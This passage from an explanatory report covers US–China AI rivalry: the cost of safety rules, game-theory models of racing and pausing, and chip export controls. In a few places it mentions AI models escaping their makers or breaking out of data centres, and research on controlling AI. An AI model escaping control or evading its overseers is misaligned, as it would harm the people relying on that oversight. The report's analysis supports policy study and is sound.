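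The rivalry probably does more damage to trust than to the flow of technical papers. Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown and warned about Chinese AI, and China's foreign ministry responded to the warning. Chen reports that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper efforts at global governance. The Action Plan presents a similar problem because it treats international bodies that work on AI rules partly as places to counter Chinese influence. A Chinese official who reads either document has some reason to suspect that American talk of safety is meant to keep China behind.

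### What safety rules would cost

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in November 2025 that the usual choice between safety and beating China is mostly imaginary, because the safety rules that people actually propose are so cheap. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. They would require the largest AI companies to do roughly the following:

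- publish the rules that their models are supposed to follow, and a safety policy
- leave whistleblowers alone
- test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties, for example by attacking infrastructure or creating biological weapons
- tell the government if the answer is yes, or if something of the kind happens during testing.

Astral Codex Ten bases its estimate of what the tests would cost on two non-profits that already do similar work, METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets it estimates at about $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allows $25 million because a big company pays higher salaries. He guesses that OpenAI's GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would be about a thousandth of the total. People who had worked at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 per cent. He adds another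 1 per cent for the rules that safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

Alexander thinks America's tenfold advantage in compute gives it a lead of one to two years. If rules raise the cost of training by 2 per cent, the advantage falls to about 9.8 times. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of months to the lead, a rule that raises costs by a fraction *c* shortens the lead by a fraction log(1 + *c*) / log 10. For 2 per cent, that is 0.9 per cent of the lead, or three to six days.

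He also considers a case in which he is wrong by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules, which would double the cost of training. The table compares both cases with a six-month halt by the United States alone, for which Alexander gives no estimate. The last column uses a gap of three to six months between the two countries' best models, as most 2026 estimates suggest. That gap is smaller than his, probably because methods leak and Chinese companies copy.

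| Measure | Compute advantage afterwards | Cost to a lead of 12–24 months | Cost to a lead of 3–6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3–6 days | 1–2 days |
| Rules that double training costs | 5 times | 4–7 months | 1–2 months |
| Six-month halt by the United States alone | 10 times | 6 months | The whole lead |

The argument holds up very well for testing and reporting rules. They would shorten the American lead by only a few days under either estimate of its size, and the loss would still be small if Alexander had underestimated it several times over. Anyone who opposes such a rule because of China needs to explain why a few days matter so much. By Alexander's figures, allowing Nvidia to sell its best chips to China would do far more harm to the American position, cutting the advantage to about twofold.

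The argument does not work for a halt, which shortens the American lead by a day for every day it lasts, however little paperwork it involves. The United States might be less than six months ahead. The table may exaggerate the loss, because Chinese companies might also slow down without new American models to copy, and America would still have ten times as many chips after the halt and could regain some of its lead. But Alexander's figure of 1 or 2 per cent does not show that a long pause by one country would be safe, and he does not use it that way. He notes instead that most people who want a halt, including the campaign group PauseAI, want it to bind China as well.

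Some proposals fall in between, such as Amodei's idea of a law that would require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's current 14. Researchers could do other work in the meantime, so the true delay would be shorter, but the delays would add up because companies release new models often. A government with a lead of only three to six months would have a legitimate reason to ask what China would do during the wait. Alexander's sums are little help in judging rules like this, which mainly take up time rather than money.

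A 2024 Colorado law requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions about people to check it every year for discrimination. Alexander thinks laws like this, which regulate the users of AI, could hurt the United States much more than rules for its developers, because China plans to win by putting AI to use widely, and a small business cannot absorb legal costs the way OpenAI can. If he is right, politicians who oppose safety rules for developers in the name of competition with China are opposing the less harmful kind of regulation.

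Competition with China was a much better reason for Trump's second refusal than for his first. In May he put off a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government, which could hardly have ended America's lead. A 30-day review before release need not stop a company from training its next model or using the finished one internally. In September he rejected calls for an actual slowdown, but even then competition with China was not a reason to reject Amodei's version, under which companies would slow down only by as much as they were ahead.

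### When fear of a rival helps

Concern about national security can also lead governments to take AI risk more seriously. The best evidence is the order that Trump postponed. His administration had repealed Biden's rules and promised to cut red tape, but by June it was asking to examine models before release. Fear of cyberattacks had prompted this change, which years of warnings about superintelligence had failed to do. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with pre-release testing. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026), in Scientific American, treats it as a sharp change of policy.

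The Action Plan also contains some safety policy, which it justifies almost entirely by security. It calls for research into how to control AI models and how to work out what happens inside them (interpretability), because armed forces cannot rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. It also wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test leading American models for dangerous abilities, because foreign adversaries will probably have the same abilities soon. Some of the experiments that would help make weapons dependable are ones that researchers who fear losing control of superintelligence would also fund.

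Protection against theft is another shared interest. Brundage lists poor security among the ways companies cut corners, and fear of Chinese spies is a good reason to fix it. Alexander adds that a secure data centre is harder for a spy to break into and for an AI to break out of, and that SB 53, which safety advocates supported, had the strictest cybersecurity requirements of any AI law at the time. Chips that report their location would help stop smuggling now and could help monitor an international pause later.

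How far this goes depends on which risks officials fear. An official worried about hackers wants to know whether a model can break into a power station's computers. One worried about loss of control also needs to know whether the model would do so without being asked, and whether it would stop when told. Capability tests still help with loss of control. METR's reassurance about Anthropic's July models rested mainly on their limited capabilities, and it would take tests of dangerous abilities to find out if that changed. But a government that learns only what a model can do might conclude that better computer security is enough.

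The measures adopted so far are also easy to avoid. A company could decline to share a model under the June order without breaking any rule. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft order to create a self-regulatory body for the developers of the most advanced models has stalled. Security concerns can also weaken officials' support for safety measures. The June order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA, which runs the classified tests, also breaks into foreign computer systems, so other NSA staff may want to use a model that alarms its testers.

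## What game theory says about racing and pausing

Countries, like competing companies, may find it too risky to be careful if their rivals aren't. Game theory is the mathematics of situations like this, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Researchers have used it to build several models of the AI race. The models differ on whether self-interested governments could both stop racing, mostly because of a few assumptions about who would cause a catastrophe and who would be harmed by it.

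### Two games with the same choices

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race to AGI or hold back. The table shows what one country gets in each case, and higher numbers are better. The other country faces the same payoffs.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 7 | 5 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 3 | 1 |
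| Both race | 5 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing gives a payoff of 7 rather than 6, and if the rival races, it gives 5 rather than 3. So both countries race and get 5, although they would each have got 6 if both had held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

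In the coordination game, a country that races alone gets 5, which is less than the 6 it gets when both hold back, so neither country wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. But if its rival races, a country gets 3 by racing too and only 1 by holding back. Two countries can therefore get stuck in a race that neither wants because neither trusts the other to stop. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

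Game theorists call a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual racing is an equilibrium, while in the coordination game mutual restraint is one too. Aschenbrenner in effect claims that governments are in a prisoner's dilemma when he argues that they would be too tempted to break a treaty on superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose revised payoffs in which racing alone is worth exactly as much as mutual restraint, which puts their game on the border between the two.

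### Rivals, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams of developers, rather than countries, trying to build the first powerful AI. Most later work builds on this model. Chance determines how capable each team is, and each then chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. If its safety level is 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

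Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to another team. At 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity equals 1/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the same as in the earlier example of racing and caution. If a team thinks the gap between a rival's success and loss of control is nine times the gap between its own success and the rival's, its enmity is only 0.1, however much it dislikes the rival.

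If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the highest capability a team could have, *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. If μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity between the five teams reduces that chance to 20 per cent.

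Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams have more information. With two teams and the same μ and enmity, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and a leader does the same to stay ahead when it can see a rival close behind.

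This seems to contradict Kreps, who wants governments to share more information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh that is closer to Kreps's view, because in it hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. The kind of information probably matters. Knowing that a rival is close behind is a reason to hurry, while knowing that it is keeping its promise to slow down is a reason to slow down too. In Gan's own model, laboratories that shared the technology itself, by publishing all their findings at once, would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, because none could get ahead.

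### When mutual restraint is stable

In a RAND Corporation report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask which of the two games the United States and China are playing. In their model, exactly one country builds AGI. That country gets a benefit, *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*, because it can still adopt the technology. If both countries race or both hold back, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than a half.

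If either country races, both pay a cost, *c*. This stands for the danger of losing control of AGI, but also for misuse of AI to make weapons and for a crisis between great powers. It already takes account of how likely these things are. The payoffs are:

- **Both hold back:** 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*
- **Racing alone:** (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*
- **Holding back alone:** *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*
- **Both race:** 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*

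Compared with mutual restraint, a country that races alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of being first, but loses *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, and in a coordination game if it is smaller.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. The gain is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, so a cost of 1 produces the prisoner's dilemma in the table above and a cost of 3 produces the coordination game. A larger share for the loser would make restraint easier. If *B* were 6, the gain would be only 1, and any cost above 1 would produce the coordination game.

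Even a very large *c* does not guarantee restraint. If one country races, both lose *c* whatever the other does, so the other does better by 2 if it races too, however large *c* is. A larger *c* does reduce the trust a country needs in its rival. Given these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than the gain from racing alone divided by *c*. If *c* is just above 2, it must be almost certain that its rival will hold back. If *c* is 3, the chance must be more than two-thirds, and if *c* is 10, more than 20 per cent.

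This is probably the most useful result in the RAND model, because it separates two things that arguments about treaties tend to confuse. Whether a government would want to cheat on a rival that was keeping its promise depends on how the danger compares with the prize, but whether it would risk making the same promise also depends on how much it trusts the rival.

### A race that lasts for years

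Real governments can change their minds as they watch each other. In game theory, repetition sometimes makes cooperation possible. If two sides know they will play a prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth round, so neither has a reason to in the ninth, and so on back to the first. If they don't know which round will be last, fear of future punishment can keep both cooperating.

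AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a chance in each round that AGI arrives. Until it does, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress, such as sales and higher productivity.

In the first case, each country picks a policy and never changes it. With a cost of 1, which would normally mean a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can still be stable if a country that holds back earns enough more in each round than one that races alone. The difference has to be 0.11 if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in a round, 1 if the chance is 50 per cent, and 4 if it is 80 per cent. It's doubtful that holding back would earn more, because the company with the best model usually attracts more customers. But racing requires spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which could reduce its returns for years.

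In the next version of the model, each country can respond to the other. Both hold back until one races, and then both race forever, a policy that game theorists call a grim trigger. If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, restraint is stable when the cost, *c*, is greater than the gain from racing alone multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the round when a country first races. With a gain of 2 and a cost of 1, that chance has to be below 50 per cent.

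A round in this model is roughly the time it takes a country to notice that its rival has started to race and to respond. If that takes two years, and AGI might well arrive within two years, the threat of punishment would have almost no effect. If it takes a month, the threat could deter even countries that would otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma. Faster detection therefore has the same effect as slower progress (the section on agreements covers how countries could detect cheating). The threat also gets weaker as AGI gets closer, which is when the temptation to cheat is most dangerous.

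Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), begins with a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. Cooperation would give both the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, the arrival of "wonder weapons" based on AGI, and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds existential risks that build up over time. In both papers, a large enough shared danger can change the game, but their findings differ on whether repeated play helps.

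### Four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a country's own interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. Each country in their model either races or pauses, and the outcome depends on four quantities:

- The **capability gap** is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
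- The **winner's advantage**, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and seeing the rival win safely is worth 1 − *W*.
- The **cost of loss of control**, *C*, falls on both countries and can be greater than 1.
- The **uncertainty**, σ, determines how much luck affects who wins.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while one that pauses and wins has no such risk. They base the 15 per cent figure loosely on surveys of researchers and express it as a safety level, *s*, of 0.85.

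If both countries do the same thing, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/σ)). If only one country races, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^((1 − *s*)/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1. Two equally capable countries would then each have a 50 per cent chance of winning if they did the same thing, but a country that raced alone would have an 82 per cent chance.

Suppose the countries are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so *W* is 1. *C* then means the same as *L* in the earlier example. The table gives one country's expected payoff for three values of *C*.

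| *C* | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Depends on trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues describe three worlds, depending on the value of *C*. In Preemption, where *C* is below about 1.6, a country does better by racing even if its rival pauses, so both race. In Trust, where *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each country wants to do whatever its rival does, as in the coordination game. In Safe Harmony, where *C* is above 8.9, a country does better by pausing even if its rival races.

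As before, loss of control scores 0 and a country's own controlled success scores 100. Both countries race if they score the rival's success below about 61. If they score it above about 90, each pauses regardless of what the other does. Between those scores, the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one country is ahead. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both countries do the same thing. Suppose *C* is 2, which would put equally capable countries in the world of Trust. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it still has a 62 per cent chance of winning if the laggard races, and would rather win safely. But the laggard races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The risk of catastrophe is then about 6 per cent (15 per cent of 38 per cent), compared with 15 per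 cent if both race and none if both pause.

In this example the laggard starts to pause when *C* exceeds 3.6. The leader is already pausing by then, so the two countries no longer need to trust each other. A gap therefore rules out mutual restraint at some moderate values of *C*, but makes it much more secure at higher values, where equally matched countries would still have to rely on trust. This gives some support to Amodei's hope that a leader would use part of its lead for safety. Widening the gap, as chip controls are meant to do, could therefore either rule out mutual restraint or make it more secure, depending on *C*.

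All these thresholds move a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change, with equally capable countries | Both race if *C* is below | Each pauses even alone if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* is 0.7 instead of 1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

The effect of σ is the most troubling because nobody knows how to measure σ. It represents how little a lead or a sprint affects who builds superintelligence first. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it. Doubling σ cuts the threshold for pausing alone by three-quarters.

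### Whether it ever pays to pause alone

In RAND's model, a country should never hold back if its rival is racing, but in the model of Roussel and colleagues, it should hold back if loss of control is bad enough.

The difference comes from a single assumption about how racing creates risk. In RAND's model, both countries suffer the full harm if either of them races, even if the careful one finishes first. A country that holds back alone therefore lowers its chance of winning without becoming any safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk depends on how careful the winner is. A country that pauses alone can still win 18 per cent of the time, and in those cases its pause has prevented a possible catastrophe.

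Suppose that in the RAND example the countries lose *c* only if a country that raced finishes first. When the rival races, holding back is worth 4 − 0.75*c*, because the rival wins three-quarters of the time, and racing is worth 6 − *c*. Holding back is therefore better if *c* is greater than 8. A similar calculation shows that racing alone beats mutual restraint only if *c* is less than about 2.7. With this one change, RAND's model has the same three outcomes as the other model has for equally capable countries.

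Which rule is more realistic depends on the danger. If the main worry is that the first superintelligence will escape its makers, their caution matters most. If it is that a race will cause a war, or that hackers will misuse the models countries build along the way, the danger comes from the racing itself. A loser might also keep going and build a dangerous system later, which Roussel and colleagues mention but leave out of their model.

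However, the case for pausing alone also depends on the paused country having some chance of winning. A country under a moratorium, in the ordinary sense of the word, is not building superintelligence and cannot win. If its chance were zero, the racing country would always finish first, and the risk would be 15 per cent whether one country raced or both did. Pausing alone would then never be the better choice, however high *C* was. The pause that Roussel and colleagues model is closer to slow and very careful development. Their model therefore supports taking more care than a rival, as Amodei proposes, better than it supports stopping completely.

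Gan's model of competing laboratories supports the same conclusion. When one laboratory slows to the pace that all of them would choose jointly, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, and the industry gains much less safety than it would from a rule that applied to every laboratory.

### Whether a worse catastrophe is a better deterrent

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that, contrary to common sense, people already in a race won't necessarily stop, however terrible the possible disaster. Tan imagines two countries close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy it gets the prize if the system is aligned, but both countries suffer equally if it isn't.

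Suppose AGI is worth 10, costs 1 to deploy and has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned, and a catastrophe would do 100 worth of harm to each country. The country that deploys first expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1 = −13. The country that lets its rival go first expects −20, because it bears the same risk with no chance of the benefit. Deploying is therefore better by 7, even though it has a negative expected value. If the harm were 1,000 instead, the figures would be −193 and −200, and the difference would still be 7, because each country bears the same expected harm whichever deploys first. Tan calls the conditions under which countries deploy AGI despite expecting to lose by it the "suicide region". This region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

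The argument is correct for the two options it compares, going first and letting the rival go first. But if neither country deployed AGI, both would get 0, which is much better than −13. RAND's model has the same cancellation, since a country whose rival races should race whatever *c* is. The two models differ on whether the rival might stop. Tan says that acceleration is the default once a race has begun, and expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. If both sides can still stop, a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier, as RAND describes.

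Tan would rather change the payoffs, for example by guaranteeing the loser a share of the gains. In the example above, that share would have to be about 49 per cent to remove both countries' reason to deploy AGI too early. Few winners would agree to give up that much, but smaller shares would still reduce the pressure. Similar changes make racing less attractive in the other models, whether through less enmity, a larger *B* or a smaller *W*.

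A 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, makes the simplest case that the race is a coordination game. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it alone, that side either keeps control and wins, or loses control and causes a catastrophe. Building it alone is tempting only if the gain from winning, multiplied by the chance of keeping control, is greater than the harm from a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance of losing control. If a catastrophe would be *k* times as bad as winning would be good, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of losing control exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50 per cent if the harm equals the gain, 10 per cent if the harm is nine times as large, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as large.

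The essay replied to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that restraint could work only if the chance of catastrophe was "well north of 50%", because a country that held back would be helpless if its rival succeeded. The reply points out that the fear of losing does not appear in the formula. That fear cannot turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, because a country has nothing to fear from a rival that is holding back.

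That is right, but the more a country fears losing the race, the more it needs to trust its rival before holding back. Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the chance of losing control is 20 per cent. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44 per cent likely to do the same. If losing is three times as bad, that threshold rises to 62 per cent. Ash's worry therefore justifies wanting strong assurances, but it is a poor reason to think that a treaty could never work.

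A reader of the essay raised a different objection, that the prize might be as large as the catastrophe. A politician or company boss who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning enormously, and for them the necessary risk would be closer to 50 per cent than to 1 per cent. Others doubt that speed is worth much even from a selfish point of view. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argues this in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026).

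### What the models cannot show

Researchers choose the payoffs in these models, including the values of the prize and the catastrophe, rather than measuring them. The models show which assumptions lead to which conclusions, and that racing isn't necessarily in a country's interest. But they can't establish whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma today. The models of RAND and of Roussel and colleagues also make restraint look better by assuming that it removes the extra danger completely and that AGI or superintelligence arrives anyway. Restraint would be worth less if careful development still carried a substantial risk, or if a pause also delayed cures for diseases by many years.

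Each country in the models is also a single player with one set of interests, but a president who wants to hold back has to restrain several companies that are racing one another. The threat of catastrophe alone may not restrain them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that when the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Splitting the same resources among more firms makes this worse, because it shifts money from safety to speed.

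In Gan's model of competition within an industry, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the chance is about 4 per cent. Most of the model's inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, or are Gan's own assumptions, so the results illustrate the effect of competition rather than predict its size. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race because each company would still gain as much by going faster.

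A treaty that would be good for the United States could still be bad for the politicians who have to sign it. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government faces an election every few years and may care more about the next one than about a danger ten years away.

The most serious difficulty is probably that the two governments may disagree about the danger. Suppose, in the RAND example, that both agree a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, but the American government thinks racing raises the probability of one by 3 percentage points and the Chinese government thinks 1. The expected loss from racing is then 3 for the United States and 1 for China. China sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. The United States sees a coordination game, but it knows that China will race, so it races too. Doubt in either government is enough to start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid.

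Disagreement about the probability matters as much as disagreement about the harm. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that thought racing was just as fast but carried only a 1 per cent risk would join a mutual pause only if *C* exceeded 38, instead of 1.6. Their published figures cannot show this because they use one number for both the danger of racing and the speed it gives.

Two governments that fear a catastrophe can still end up racing if each thinks the other is more reckless. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two countries' chances of building aligned AGI. If a country puts its own chance at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, it gains another 10 by going first. The premium rises with the size of the loss, so a country that fears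 a catastrophe more has a stronger incentive to race. This fits what several company leaders have said about why they build the technology they warn about, and Amodei's belief that Chinese projects would take greater risks carries the same danger.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public are taking loss of control more seriously, which would bring a moratorium closer. They point to the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and the creation of government safety institutes. But most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and Trump has since repealed the Biden order they cite. Tan, by contrast, observes that the race sped up in 2024 and 2025 just as the warnings grew louder.

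Some experimental evidence also suggests that people in a race pay less attention to the size of the risk than the models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers in a game where unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps a round and safe development 1 step. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, which was capped at 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

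Players in the 90 per cent group chose unsafe development about as often as those in the 60 per cent group, and a separate test of how much risk each person liked to take did not predict their choices. In an analysis of 338 players that the researchers had not planned, people were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and they tended to do it more when they were behind. If governments behave like this, early and visible restraint might do more to slow a race than another warning about its dangers. But the players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment did not test how people would behave if one player's recklessness could ruin both.

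## What chip export controls do to the risk

Chip controls are the hardest case for anyone who calls the rivalry a distraction, because a ban meant to help the United States win could also reduce the risk of losing control of AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay opposing the controls, traces the idea of restricting compute partly to safety researchers who saw hardware as a practical place to limit dangerous AI, whoever was building it. According to the essay, American policymakers narrowed the target to China in 2021 and 2022.

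### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. It scores each chip by total processing performance, which is roughly how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Since 2023, data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more have needed a licence to go to China. The bureau refuses nearly all licence applications under a "presumption of denial", but can approve them under case-by-case review.

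Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit the rules. The 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the result as the H800. The 2023 rule dropped the data-exchange condition. It also required licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then made the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but has fast memory, so it is better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

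Banning only chip sales to China would give Chinese chipmakers a home market without their best competitor. The United States therefore also restricts the machines, software and parts they need to make advanced chips. It claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, which lets it stop TSMC in Taiwan from making advanced chips for Huawei.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the export controls. Smugglers buy chips through companies in places such as Singapore and Malaysia and send them on to China. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten put the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget for chips at about $50 million a year, which experts thought was too little to stop the smuggling.

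### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms for the H200 in January. It moved chips that score below 21,000, and whose memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The main conditions are:

- Shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
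- The sales must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users.

The government also collects a 25 per cent tariff on H200 sales. The table shows how these terms fit with the other chip rules, including those of November 2026.

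| Export | Rule |
|---|---|
| H200s and similar or weaker chips, from the United States to China | Case-by-case review on the terms above |
| More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, to China | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies | Case-by-case review |
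| Advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Licence needed, unless the buyer's headquarters are in the United States |

The rule on rented compute starts to apply at a combined score of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, in one data centre or several linked ones. The best American companies use far more, but by the usual rule of thumb for training, 760 could still train a model on 10 trillion tokens in about eight months if it needed as much arithmetic per token as China's Kimi K3. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so nobody can yet say how well the rule works.

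Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The H200 would stay under case-by-case review.

### What happened to the H200

By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) cites a congressional report for these figures. The figures include 150,000 chips for Tencent, enough to complete the eight-month training run described above in a little over a day.

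Few of these chips seem to have arrived. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was delaying them. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing allowed the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

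Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, although the rules still allow it to.

### How much the controls slow China

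Chinese companies own an estimated 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. Astral Codex Ten cites 2025 projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The last column of the table uses Astral Codex Ten's rule that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, and assumes that each doubling is worth the same amount of time.

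| Scenario for 2026 | American additions compared with China's | China's share of the two countries' new compute | Lead implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 times | 3% | 18–36 months |
| Smuggling at the usual rate | 10 times | 9% | 12–24 months |
| Sales of a newer chip than the H200 allowed | About 2 times | 33% | 4–7 months |

If these projections were right, smuggled chips would supply about two-thirds of China's new compute, and better enforcement would matter more than most changes to the written rules. But the projections are a year old, and the last column treats one year's additions as each country's whole stock of chips.

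The gap between the two countries' best models is only about three to six months, much less than the compute figures imply. One reason is that Chinese developers have not been limited to the chips they could legally buy, though critics take the small gap as proof that the controls have failed. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centres outside China. It also cites a forecast by the bank Jefferies that the November rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, roughly five or six times what the H200 sales would bring in at their third-quarter rate. Not all of that revenue comes from Chinese users, but the foreign data centres may have mattered much more than the H200 decision, which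 got most of the attention.

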